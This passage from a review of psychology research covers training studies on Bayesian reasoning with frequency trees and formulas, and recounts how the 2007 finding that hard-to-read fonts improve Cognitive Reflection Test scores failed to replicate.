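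Hoffrage and colleagues see natural frequencies, which summarise such a series of events, as a link between the two kinds of experiment. Kunzelmann and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Armstrong and Spaniol, who found that younger and older adults understood diagnostic test results better when they had experienced the probabilities. This agrees with the ecological rationality account, but people who watch a series of cases also avoid the difficult sentences and most of the arithmetic.

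The contrast between the two traditions may also depend on how researchers judged answers. Edwards was fairly satisfied even with revisions that were too small. In most experiments with written problems, his participants would have scored zero for missing the exact number.

People also learn poorly from experience when the disease is rare. In the mammography problem, only 8 women in 1,000 have both cancer and a positive test. Someone who watched 100 randomly chosen women be screened would have a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of never seeing such a case, and could reasonably conclude that a positive mammogram never means cancer. An experimenter can prevent this by showing thousands of cases or choosing a more common disease, but a doctor who relies on her own patients cannot.

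## Training that lasts and people who succeed with percentages

Doctors and lawyers usually receive statistics as percentages, without a diagram. Natural frequencies help them only if somebody converts the numbers or they learn to do it themselves. Psychologists have tried to teach this skill in courses lasting from a few minutes to two hours. Most then tested people on new problems stated in percentages, and several repeated the test weeks later to measure retention.

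### Frequency trees against the formula

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem and others to turn them into counts. The second group learned to draw a frequency tree or a frequency grid, in which each square stands for one case. Fenwick and colleagues report that almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Right after training, accuracy was about 60% with the formula and between 75% and 90% with trees or grids.

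Five weeks later, the people who had learned to use counts did about as well as before, while accuracy with the formula had fallen to around 20%. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer paid for correct answers, however, accuracy with the formula stayed at about 70%. Some of the people who had learned the formula said in interviews that they had practised to earn the bonus. So people can retain the formula if they have a reason to revise it, but most have no such reason after a single lesson, which makes 20% the more realistic figure.

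Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage (2002), in *Teaching bayesian reasoning*, found a similar gap among medical students after a one-hour classroom tutorial. One group learned frequency trees and the other learned the formula. Before the tutorial, 0.9% of the first group's solutions and 3% of the second group's were correct. Two months after it, 47% of the first group and 16% of the second reached correct solutions.

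The teaching methods seem to differ mainly in how well people remember them. In Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, experimenters taught 113 students to solve a mammogram problem with Bayes' theorem, a 2 × 2 table, a frequency grid or a frequency tree. All four groups did equally well on new problems right after the lesson. Four weeks later, the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others.

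Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage attributed their result to the simpler calculation that natural frequencies allow. But this explanation is weaker here than for problems that already contain counts. A student who draws a tree for the mammography problem has to work out 1% of 1,000 women, 80% of the resulting 10 and 9.6% of the other 990, then divide 8 by the sum of 8 and 95. She works mostly with whole numbers but does one more multiplication than the formula requires. The tree's main advantage may be that she can rebuild it from an ordinary understanding of groups of people, whereas a partly forgotten formula is hard to reconstruct.

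### Training with chances

*How to Train Your Bayesian* (Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2015) tested two explanations of why training works. If it works by teaching people to use counts of cases, training that describes chances for one person should work less well. If it works by teaching people to see which groups are subsets of others, the wording should make no difference. The researchers trained some students with frequencies and others with chances, gave both groups diagrams, and compared them with untrained students.

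Fenwick and colleagues report that between 64% and 74% of answers were correct after the training, and about 55% a week later. They found no sign that either wording was better. The data were five times as likely if the two courses worked equally well as if they did not, which is moderate evidence that they worked equally well. Sirota and his co-authors concluded that students had learned the structure of the problem, as the nested sets account predicts.

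This is evidence against a special role for counting, and so against the evolutionary side of the ecological rationality account. It does not weaken Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument about arithmetic, which applies equally to chances. The diagrams may have hidden a difference between the wordings, since they showed both groups the subsets. A week is also short compared with the two months in Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage's study.

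### Five groups of law and medical students

Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*. They randomly assigned 255 law students and 260 medical students to one of four computer courses, each about half an hour long, or to no course. Three courses taught students to turn percentages into natural frequencies, using a double tree, a unit square or no diagram. A unit square is a square divided into rectangles whose areas match the sizes of the groups. The fourth course taught the probability tree that German schools use.

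All the test problems gave percentages and no diagram, but students could draw on paper. In one of the legal problems, 5% of the men tested are the child's father. The paternity test is positive for every father and for 10% of the other men, so a man who tests positive has a 34.5% chance of being the father. Steib and colleagues accepted answers within half a percentage point of the correct one. Nobody dropped out before the last test, about eight weeks after the course.

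Before the course, students solved about 15% of the problems. The table gives the later scores that the researchers' statistical model implies for a student with an average school mathematics grade. It also gives the share of students who still drew the diagram from their course.

| Course | Correct straight after | Correct after eight weeks | Drew the diagram after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
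| Double tree, natural frequencies | 72% | 57% | 50% |
| Probability tree | 58% | 38% | 78% |
| Natural frequencies, no diagram | 56% | 34% | Not taught |
| Unit square, natural frequencies | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| No course | 26% | 25% | Not taught |

Students without a course gained about ten points, perhaps because two of the questions appeared in all three tests. After eight weeks, students taught natural frequencies without a diagram had gained only nine points more than this group, while those taught with the double tree had gained 32 points more. Earlier experimenters who compared only two kinds of instruction could not separate the effect of instruction from the effect of practice.

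The school method did about as well as natural frequencies without a diagram. This seems to contradict the earlier studies, but the school course used percentages with a diagram, while the other used counts without one. Experienced teachers had also helped to design the school course. After eight weeks, the double tree did 19 points better than the probability tree, but the two differed in both number format and diagram shape. To find out how much the counts contributed, the researchers would have needed another group that learned a double tree with percentages.

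Students remembered the probability tree best, probably because they knew it from school, yet their scores fell by 20 points, so drawing the right diagram was not enough to solve the problem. Few students could still draw a unit square after eight weeks. The square must be drawn to scale, which is nearly impossible when the base rate is very low. But immediately after the three courses with diagrams, students were less likely to make the familiar mistake of giving the hit rate as their answer. The course on natural frequencies without a diagram reduced this mistake no more than having no course did.

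### Who gains most from a course

Steib and colleagues also recorded each student's final school grade in mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 15. The medical students averaged 12.7 and the law students 9.7, and the medical students did clearly better in all three tests.

Students with better grades also tended to gain more. Before the course, a student whose grade was one standard deviation above average solved about 5 percentage points more of the problems than an average student. The course on natural frequencies without a diagram then raised that student's score by about 6 percentage points more than it raised the average student's. Education researchers call this a "Matthew effect", after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

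The double tree was an exception only on the same-day test, where strong and weak students gained about equally from it. Steib and colleagues present it as suited to every level of ability, but eight weeks later, the model's estimates imply an extra gain of about 9 points for each standard deviation in the grade, as large as in any of the other courses. Weaker students could follow the method on the day but seem to have retained less of it.

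Earlier lessons on the same subject may also matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, showed 231 students at two South Korean medical schools a 15-minute video explaining either the frequency tree or the formula. Korean medical schools mostly teach the formula, and about 60% of the students had already taken a class on the accuracy of medical tests.

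Immediately after the video, students answered 87% of the questions correctly with the tree and 86% with the formula. A month later, 176 of them took another test at home, and the scores were 72% and 68%. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Kim and colleagues then looked separately at students who had never taken such a class. The second row of the table follows from their totals:

| Correct answers after one month | Taught the tree | Taught the formula |
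|---|---|---|
| No earlier class (66 students) | 75% | 59% |
| Earlier class (110 students) | 71% | 74% |

Students who were new to the subject did reliably better with the tree (p = 0.02). They also did better with it on two problems from outside medicine, by 83% to 66%. Students who had taken a class scored three points higher with the formula, but a gap that small between groups of this size could easily be chance. The safest reading is that they did equally well with either method. Kim and colleagues recommend teaching the tree early, before students get used to the formula. They think habit plays a part here, as it did when German students turned counts back into percentages.

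Kim and colleagues planned this comparison of subgroups only after they had registered the trial, so it needs repeating. The scores also look high next to those from other studies because the questions were multiple choice. Students got 69% right before watching either video. In one question, the base rate was 1%, the hit rate 90% and the false-alarm rate 9%, which gives a posterior probability of 9.2%. The three wrong options were the base rate, the hit rate and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (81%). A student who knew only that the answer should be low, but higher than the base rate, could choose correctly without calculating.

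### Training does not make the format irrelevant

People who have learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies still benefit when a problem already gives the frequencies. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, a 2023 study by Feufel and colleagues, medical students took a one-hour course on drawing frequency trees. Steib and colleagues report that the students' success after the course still depended on whether the problems contained natural frequencies or probabilities.

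Training also helps when problems are already in natural frequencies. *Improving Accuracy on Bayesian Inference Problems Using a Brief Tutorial* (Talboy and Schneider, 2017) used only such problems. Fenwick and colleagues report that about 70% to 72% of participants solved at least one problem after less than ten minutes of instruction, compared with just under 55% of those without it. The tutorial emphasised the difference between the hit rate and the posterior probability, which people confuse with natural frequencies as well as with percentages.

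Some successful training uses no counts of people. Starns and colleagues (2019), in *A Visualization Technique for Bayesian Reasoning*, taught people to compare the lengths of bars. The method resembles the beam that one Salzburg student invented in 1995 to solve a problem in percentages. People's answers moved much closer to the correct odds and stayed closer when they worked without the bars. In some cases they did as well as people who had learned Bayes' theorem. The bars are hard to use, however, when a probability is very close to zero or one.

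### The expertise account

Fenwick and colleagues think these results raise the question of how a minority of people succeed with percentages. Researchers have paid little attention to this minority and have mostly asked which format helps untrained people. In their 2026 review, Fenwick and colleagues propose that people who succeed with percentages have acquired suitable tools through learning and practice. On this view, natural frequencies make some tools easier for beginners to use, but are only one of several ways to reach the right answer.

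The proposal builds on Gigerenzer's idea of an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of mental strategies that each suit particular situations. To this Fenwick and colleagues add research on experts, especially chess players, who recognise familiar patterns after years of practice and so have less to work out. They suggest five families of tools for Bayesian problems:

- formulas and other procedures for calculating with probabilities
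- diagrams, whether on paper or in the mind
- ways of working out which group is part of which
- causal explanations, such as the harmless cysts that produce false positives
- methods for untangling a difficult text

One of the procedures uses odds. In the mammography problem, a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that a woman has cancer. A positive result is 80 / 9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely if she has it. Multiplying the odds by 8.3 gives 8.3 to 99, which is the familiar probability of 7.8%. If the ultrasound scan from the two-test problem is also positive, the odds are multiplied by 95 / 4, or about 24, because that result is about 24 times as likely with cancer as without it. The odds become about 198 to 99, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%, the same as in the longer calculation. Each further test adds one division and one multiplication, whereas a frequency tree doubles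 in size. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) considered odds as an alternative for this situation in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*.

People appear to use a variety of strategies to solve Bayesian problems. In *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning*, Woike, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2023) analysed more than 10,000 answers to such problems. Six rules could explain about 64% of the answers to problems in percentages. One was Bayes' theorem and the other five were mostly familiar mistakes. People whose answers matched Bayes' theorem took longer on average, and most said they had used all three numbers in the problem.

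Fenwick and colleagues object that a correct answer does not show how someone reached it. Just as a child can find 3 × 5 by adding 5 + 5 + 5, a person can reach 7.8% without using Bayes' theorem. Some of Cosmides and Tooby's students, for example, solved a problem given in percentages by imagining a population and counting the people in it.

### How well the account fits the evidence

The evidence on experts themselves is not yet published. Fenwick and colleagues say that mathematically trained people can be highly accurate on difficult problems in percentages, but they cite their own manuscript in preparation and give no scores or number of participants. In their conclusion, they still state as fact that experts "consistently outperform novices" on the same tasks. The published support is indirect. Samples from elite universities such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology do better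 than others but still make many errors, and the medical students who did well with percentages had diagrams that already contained the answer.

Some professionals, including the midwives and physicians in earlier studies, do badly on these problems. Fenwick and colleagues reply that clinical experience is a different kind of expertise from skill with probabilities. This is plausible, since physicians can make good decisions from familiar symptoms without calculating anything. But it makes the account harder to test. Unless researchers decide in advance who counts as an expert, they can always say that someone who failed had the wrong kind of expertise.

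The training experiments support the general claim that people can learn several methods. Students in Korea did well with the formula, and so did Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's participants when they had a reason to practise. Neither of the older accounts explains much about how people acquire and keep such skills. But both explain why people who don't practise forget the formula sooner than the tree, which the new account leaves open. Fenwick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet specified how people choose among their tools, and they call the proposal "programmatic".

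They predict that general abilities such as numeracy should matter less as people become expert, because practised methods take less effort. Existing data can begin to test this. In the experiment by Steib and colleagues, mathematics grades mattered more after most of the courses than before them. This does not refute the prediction, because half an hour of instruction does not produce experts, and almost everyone scores poorly before a course, so grades can make little difference then. But it suggests that the first stage of learning widens the gap between strong and weak students, and that any narrowing would require much longer practice.

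Success on problems in percentages is also weaker evidence against a special role for natural frequencies than it seems. Fenwick and colleagues cite the large gains after training on such problems, but many of the people who improved had learned to turn the percentages into counts. In Korea, 76% of the students who watched the video on trees used frequencies in their calculations. Experts may also convert percentages to counts in their heads.

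Fenwick and colleagues recommend asking mathematicians and statisticians to think aloud while they solve problems stated in percentages, and comparing them with beginners. If most of the experts imagine 1,000 women and count, that would suggest that even experts prefer natural frequencies. If they multiply odds or work directly with the percentages, there would be much stronger evidence that several tools are equally good.

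## The hard-to-read font experiment of 2007 and its replications

A hard-to-read font can at best make people use a method they already know, whereas training teaches them a new one. Psychologists have therefore tested such fonts mostly on problems that many adults could solve but get wrong because they answer too quickly.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the best-known set of such problems. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions:

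- A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost?
- Five machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets?
- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. On which day did it cover half the lake?

The ball costs 5 cents. If it costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The answer to the second question is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, so 100 machines make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes. In the third question, the patch doubles daily and covers the whole lake on day 48, so it covers half the lake on day 47. The tempting answer is day 24.

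Frederick gave several reasons for thinking that the wrong answers come to mind first. They were by far the most common errors. Some people who answered correctly had written "10 cents" in the margin and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out "5 cents" in favour of "10 cents". People also did much better on problems where no easy answer came to mind. In one such problem, a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The method is the same as for the bat and ball (37 − 13 = 24, and 24 / 2 = 12 cents for the bagel), but the reader has to calculate from the start.

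The 3,428 people in Frederick's studies, most of them university students, averaged 1.24 out of 3. A third scored zero, and 17% scored 3. The 121 people he tested at Princeton University averaged 1.63, and 26% scored 3.

### The experiment at Princeton

People who solved the bat-and-ball problem thought it was harder than those who got it wrong did: they guessed that 62% of others would solve it, while those who answered "10 cents" guessed 92%. This suggests that people might do better if they were warned that a problem was difficult. It is not strong evidence, because people who have just noticed a trap have a good reason to call the problem hard.

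Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007), in *Overcoming intuition*, proposed that hard-to-read print can serve as a warning that a first answer may be wrong. In their account, readers notice that small grey letters take effort to read, but they mistake the cause and conclude that the problem itself is difficult. They then trust their first answer less and start to think deliberately, which gives them a chance to find the mistake.

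To test this, the researchers recruited 40 Princeton undergraduates at the student campus centre and randomly gave each one of two versions of the test. One version was in black 12-point Myriad Web, and the other was in the same typeface but in very pale grey 10-point italics. On a five-point scale of reading difficulty, thirteen other people gave the grey font an average of 3.08 and the black one 1.54.

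Students given hard-to-read print averaged 2.45 correct answers, compared with 1.90 for those given normal print. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) report in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems* that each group had 20 students and that the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). With normal print, 90% of the students made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those with hard-to-read print.

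The second pair of figures makes the effect look larger than the first pair does, because a student who misses a single question counts as having made a mistake. The share with at least one mistake can therefore fall steeply when scores change on only one question. Overall, the students answered 63% of the questions correctly with normal print and 82% with hard-to-read print.

### How the result became famous

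Daniel Kahneman described the experiment in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), giving the figures of 90% and 35%. He wrote that "performance was better with the bad font" and explained that mental strain makes people think more carefully. Malcolm Gladwell and Alter also used the experiment in their books *David and Goliath* (2013) and *Drunk Tank Pink* (2013), respectively. By the time Meyer and colleagues wrote their paper, more than 133 academic articles had cited the experiment, usually without qualification.

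Some of Kahneman's readers were curious about the finding but cautious. In an online discussion called *Low legibility of Cognitive Reflection Test dramatically improves performance*, one joked about taking exams upside down, and another advised testing the method first. A third pointed out that the effort of recognising letters might leave less energy for the arithmetic, so one could just as well have predicted lower scores.

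*The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016), a guest post on the Learning Scientists' education blog, cites the 2007 paper but reports that the effect on problem solving is "actually non-existent". It credits a reader with pointing out the new evidence against the effect.

### Longer thinking without better answers

The first published attempt to repeat the experiment was *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), a collaboration between three laboratories. Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested several kinds of reasoning problem. In five experiments, hard-to-read print made people think for longer but did not make them more accurate, less confident or more likely to change their answers.

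Thompson and colleagues' results contradict most of the steps in the 2007 explanation. If people took the font as a sign of difficulty, they should have felt less sure of their first answers, but their confidence stayed the same. They did think for longer when the font was hard to read, and slower reading does not explain the difference. People gave quick, intuitive answers equally fast in both fonts when asked for them, and the difference in thinking time remained after the researchers allowed for reading time. Thompson and colleagues suggested that hard print might make people vaguely uneasy, and that most of them use the extra time to justify their first answer.

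Thompson and colleagues used the Cognitive Reflection Test in three of their experiments. At the Technion, a leading technical university in Israel, 150 people averaged 1.84 with normal print and 2.09 with hard-to-read print. The other two samples did slightly worse with the hard-to-read print. 282 Canadians recruited mostly through local websites averaged 1.17 with normal print and 1.02 with hard-to-read print, and 164 people at the University of Saskatchewan averaged 1.15 and 0.94. None of these differences was statistically reliable. But in the last two experiments, one of them at the Technion, hard-to-read print seemed to help the participants with the highest cognitive ability. Since the 2007 experiments had used students from elite universities, Thompson and colleagues proposed that the effect might exist only for people with high cognitive ability.

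Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley (2013), in *Disfluency prompts analytic thinking*, replied that hard-to-read print leads people to think more but does not always make them more accurate. They argued that the problems had been too difficult for many of Thompson's participants, who would have got them wrong however long they thought. They also said they had already shown in 2007 that hard-to-read print lowers confidence.

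In a further reply, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) rejected both points. The Technion participants had scored about as well as the Princeton students, so the questions were not too hard for them, yet only the most able participants had benefited from the hard-to-read font. The arithmetic is also simple enough for most college students. The difficult part is noticing that the first answer is wrong, which the font was supposed to help with. Alter and his co-authors had measured confidence in separate groups, who either did a different task or looked at the problems without solving them, whereas Thompson and colleagues had asked people how confident they were in answers they had just given.

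The 2013 defence also weakened the original claim. In 2007, Alter and his co-authors had inferred from higher scores that hard-to-read print made people think more deeply. If such print can make people think more without improving their answers, low scores no longer count against the theory, but the font is also much less useful in practice.

### Seventeen experiments with 7,367 people

Meyer and colleagues combined the Princeton experiment, Thompson's three and 13 new ones of their own. They also asked a mailing list of decision researchers for unpublished attempts, but nobody reported another direct replication. The new experiments took place between 2009 and 2014 in laboratories, online and in public places.

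These are the average scores out of 3, with the experiments ordered from the largest standardised benefit to the largest loss:

| Participants | Number | Normal print | Hard-to-read print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University (the original) | 40 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| Technion (Thompson) | 150 | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Yale University, summer session | 247 | 1.58 | 1.72 |
| Yale University | 208 | 2.07 | 2.11 |
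| University of Michigan | 114 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| New Haven residents | 87 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Online workers | 5,191 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Chapman University | 96 | 1.83 | 1.79 |
| Yale University | 197 | 2.27 | 2.22 |
| Technion | 90 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| New Haven residents | 105 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Canadians online (Thompson) | 282 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Yale University | 134 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| University of Saskatchewan (Thompson) | 164 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
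| Yale University | 84 | 2.14 | 1.95 |
| Georgia Southern University | 107 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| New Haven residents | 71 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| **All participants** | **7,367** | **1.43** | **1.42** |

Only the original experiment found a statistically significant benefit. Scores were higher with the hard-to-read font in six experiments, higher with normal print in ten, and no different in one. In the pooled data, people given the hard-to-read font scored 0.01 points lower than people given normal print (95% confidence interval from 0.06 lower to 0.05 higher). If the true benefit had been a quarter as large as the one reported in 2007, an analysis of this size would almost certainly have detected it.

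About 70% of the participants came from a single experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Without that experiment, the averages are 1.57 with normal print and 1.53 with hard-to-read print, so it does not explain the result. Meyer and colleagues also found no reliable effect when they counted each experiment equally.

The fonts in the new experiments were hard enough to read. Most of the experiments used the same pale grey italics as the original or something similar. The online workers rated the hard font 3.7 out of 5 for difficulty on average and the normal one 1.8, a wider gap than in the Princeton ratings.

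In the four experiments that recorded time, people typically took 50 seconds to answer the three questions in normal print and 53 seconds in hard-to-read print (p = 0.003). The extra three seconds could be reading time, or people may have been wondering why the print was so bad. A study at Georgia Southern University also measured pupil size, since pupils tend to widen when people think hard, and found no difference between the fonts.

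After the paper came out, Meyer mentioned two further experiments. One, in a classroom at Dartmouth College, had found a benefit, but a small experiment by his co-author Terence Burnham had not. These brought the total to two successes in 19 attempts.

Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested 310 people and found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts on the Cognitive Reflection Test at any level of numeracy. They also updated the meta-analysis to 18 studies. The average effect was −0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), and the data were about 152 times as likely if hard-to-read fonts have no effect as if they help.

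*Cognitive Reflection Test Performance with Arial and Sans Forgetica Font* reports a test of Sans Forgetica, a typeface with broken letters that was designed to make reading usefully difficult. The results were moderate evidence that the typeface does not raise scores either.

### Ability, format and setting

An average effect of zero could combine a benefit for some people with a loss for others. Meyer and colleagues tested in several ways whether hard-to-read print helps only the most able people.

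Yale's undergraduates are about as highly selected as Princeton's. In the four experiments run with Yale undergraduates during the academic year, the average score was 2.16 with normal print and 2.09 with hard-to-read print. When the summer students, who did slightly better with the hard-to-read print, are included, both averages are about 1.99.

The online workers and one group of Yale students also took six items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. The hard-to-read font did not raise scores among people at any level of performance on these items. The effect of the font also did not vary reliably with participants' level of education or their scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

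The best remaining support for the idea comes from entrance test scores in the two Technion experiments. The benefit of the hard font seemed to grow with these scores, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Thompson and colleagues had also first noticed the pattern in one of these two samples, so this is not an independent confirmation.

Meyer and colleagues also addressed the objection that many participants could not have solved the problems however hard they thought. In two experiments, they waited until people had answered, told them that 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days were wrong, and let them try again. Of the 5,325 participants, 2,145 then had all three answers right, so they had the necessary skill. Before the hints, this group had averaged 2.46 correct answers with normal print and 2.45 with hard-to-read print, so the font did not help them even though they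 had room to improve.

Scores were about equally spread out in the two conditions, with a variance of 1.45 for normal print and 1.44 for hard-to-read print. If hard-to-read print had raised the scores of able people and lowered or not changed the scores of others, it would have spread the scores further apart.

Only people who did best on the Raven's items spent longer on the hard-to-read questions. Meyer and colleagues were not sure how to interpret this. It fits Thompson's suggestion that able people respond differently to hard print, but in these experiments these people gained nothing from the extra time.

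The font also made no reliable difference in any of the conditions under which people took the test:

| Average score out of 3 | Normal print | Hard-to-read print |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| On a screen | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| In public places | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Online | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| In a laboratory | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| Had never seen the questions | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Had seen at least one before | 1.74 | 1.72 |

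Experiments in public places came closest to showing a benefit from the hard-to-read font. Partway through the research, the pooled result for this setting had a p-value of 0.11, so Meyer and colleagues ran one more experiment in a public place. Its participants did worse with the hard-to-read font, and the pooled p-value rose to 0.23.

They also described how recruiting volunteers in public could make the hard-to-read font appear to help when it doesn't. Someone who has agreed to fill in a questionnaire can still walk away after seeing it. If the least motivated people leave when they see the pale grey print, those who stay will be more motivated on average than the group with normal print and will score higher even if the font has no effect on thinking. The original experiment also recruited volunteers in a public place, but there is no direct evidence that anyone left.

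Finally, Meyer and colleagues tested whether the results varied between experiments in ways that none of these categories captured. The results differed no more than chance would produce if the font had the same true effect everywhere (p = 0.44), even with the original experiment included. Meyer and colleagues therefore saw no reason to keep searching for a special condition under which hard-to-read print helps.

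### How chance can produce a large effect

In a group of 20, each student accounts for five percentage points. The numbers of Princeton students who solved each question show how much depended on a few of them:

| Correct answers | Normal print (20 students) | Hard-to-read print (20 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 16 | 15 |
| Widgets | 4 | 16 |
| Lily pads | 18 | 18 |
| All three questions | 38 of 60 | 49 of 60 |

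The entire benefit came from the widgets question. On the bat-and-ball problem, which writers often use to illustrate the finding, the students with hard-to-read print did slightly worse. The widgets question also explains the figure of 90%, because only four of the 20 students with normal print solved it, so at least 16 made a mistake.

Meyer and colleagues think the normal-print group's result was the unusual one. Frederick had data from another 300 Princeton students, half of whom had solved the widgets question. If half of the 20 students with normal print had also solved it, their average score would have been 2.20 instead of 1.90, and the difference between the fonts would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.36).

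But the 16 out of 20 students who solved the widgets question in hard-to-read print are as far above one half as the 4 out of 20 who solved it in normal print are below it. No other group in the 17 experiments did as well on that question as the Princeton students with hard-to-read print. Frederick had found an average score of 1.63 at Princeton, which is much closer to the 1.90 of the students with normal print than to the 2.45 of those with hard-to-read print. On the widgets question, the group with normal print seems to have done unusually badly and the group with hard-to-read print unusually well. If half of each group had solved it, the averages would have been 2.20 with normal print and 2.15 with hard-to-read print.

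Another reason small experiments exaggerate effects is that only large observed differences reach statistical significance. With 20 students per group and scores this variable, the averages had to differ by about half a point for the result to be significant, so the experiment could not reliably detect a small effect. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 1.04 points, so even at the time the data were compatible with a benefit too small to matter.

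Researchers, journals and readers are more interested in a surprising success than in a failure. If the font had no effect and 17 teams ran this experiment, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one would find a statistically significant benefit. Here the first experiment succeeded, and the others were run only because it did.

Chance can just as easily make hard-to-read print seem harmful. In the last group of New Haven residents, Meyer and colleagues separately analyzed people who had never seen the questions before. These people's scores averaged 0.41 with normal print and 0.04 with hard-to-read print, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). If this had been the first experiment, psychologists might have tried to explain why hard-to-read print prevents people from thinking.

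Chance may still not fully explain the Princeton result. A split as wide as 4 against 16 on one question would occur by luck in fewer than one in a thousand experiments of this size. That figure somewhat overstates the case against chance, because the question was chosen after the fact as the most striking of three, and nobody had predicted an effect on widgets alone. People leaving when they saw the grey print, or some other flaw in the procedure, could have contributed. The difference did not recur. Across all 17 experiments, 45% of people solved the widgets question with normal print and 46% with hard-to-read print.

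### Citations after the failed replications

The finding still circulates. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, found it in a *Harvard Business Review* article about introducing AI tools at work. The article recommended showing automatic transcripts in a harder-to-read font so that people would notice more errors. It linked to a 2009 review by Alter and Oppenheimer that, according to Collins, does not claim that such fonts improve accuracy. He traced the idea through the review's references to the 2007 paper.

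Collins also compared citations of the original paper and the replications. The original had 344 citations in April 2015 and 1,442 by November 2025, when the paper by Thompson and colleagues had 349 and the one by Meyer and colleagues had 139. The original's count overstates how many writers still believe the result, since critics of the experiment also cite it and the 2007 paper contained three other experiments.

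## Hard-to-read fonts on other reasoning tasks

The Cognitive Reflection Test has only three questions, so hard-to-read print might still help with other kinds of problem. Psychologists have varied the font of logic puzzles, trick questions, choices between gambles and judgments of cause and effect, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that printed the same Bayesian problem in two fonts and asked people to calculate the posterior probability. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* (2018) includes no Bayesian problems in its list of tasks on which researchers had reported a benefit.

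### The nearest tests

In *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) gave students at Saarland University in Germany a set of questions in either black Arial or pale grey Monotype Corsiva, an ornate sloping typeface. Most of the study concerned choices between gambles, but the set also included a question about base rates and one that tested the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

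Both questions offered a choice of two answers. In a typical base-rate question of this type, a description suggests that a man belongs to a small group, and the reader must choose between that group and a much larger one. Someone who considers the groups' sizes can choose correctly without calculating.

Korn and colleagues found that the font made no reliable difference on either question. They list the results under the characters' names, Bill and Alex, without explaining which name belongs to which question. On the Bill question, 39% of participants were correct with normal print and 46% with hard-to-read print, while on the Alex question 53% were correct with both. Only about 60 people answered each question in each font, so the study could easily have missed a true benefit of 15 percentage points.

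The 2007 paper by Alter and colleagues includes an experiment on base-rate neglect that used facial expressions instead of fonts. Participants read about Tom W., a graduate student Kahneman and Tversky invented in 1973, and judged which subjects he was likely to be studying. His description resembles a stereotype of a computer scientist, but many more students were in subjects such as education and the humanities. Some participants frowned as they worked and others puffed out their cheeks. Alter and colleagues expected frowning, like pale grey print, to make the task feel difficult.

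Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that people who puffed out their cheeks judged Tom only by his resemblance to each stereotype, while those who frowned took some account of how common each subject was. If the effect is real, it supports the idea that a feeling of difficulty can reduce base-rate neglect. But frowning might reduce neglect even if a hard-to-read font does not. Tom's description also contains no hit rate or false-alarm rate, and a participant could give more weight to the base rate and still be far from the answer Bayes' theorem requires.

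### Syllogisms

Two other experiments in the 2007 paper did use hard-to-read print. In one, it made readers rely less on superficial cues when judging a persuasive text. In the other, 41 Princeton students solved syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A familiar example is "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly." The conclusion sounds right but doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips.

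Each student received six syllogisms, but Alter and colleagues analysed only the two of medium difficulty. They reasoned that people could solve the two easiest without thinking hard, and that even careful thought would often fail on the two hardest. On the medium two, students answered 43% correctly with normal print and 64% with hard-to-read print, a difference of less than half a problem per student. The original paper reports this difference as statistically significant at p < 0.05, but its test statistic corresponds to p = 0.051.

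Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a project that tested 28 published findings in many laboratories. They used the same two fonts as the Princeton experiments. At the original researchers' suggestion, they limited the main comparison to English-speaking participants tested in laboratories, because people at home could have enlarged the text and some translations might have needed a different typeface.

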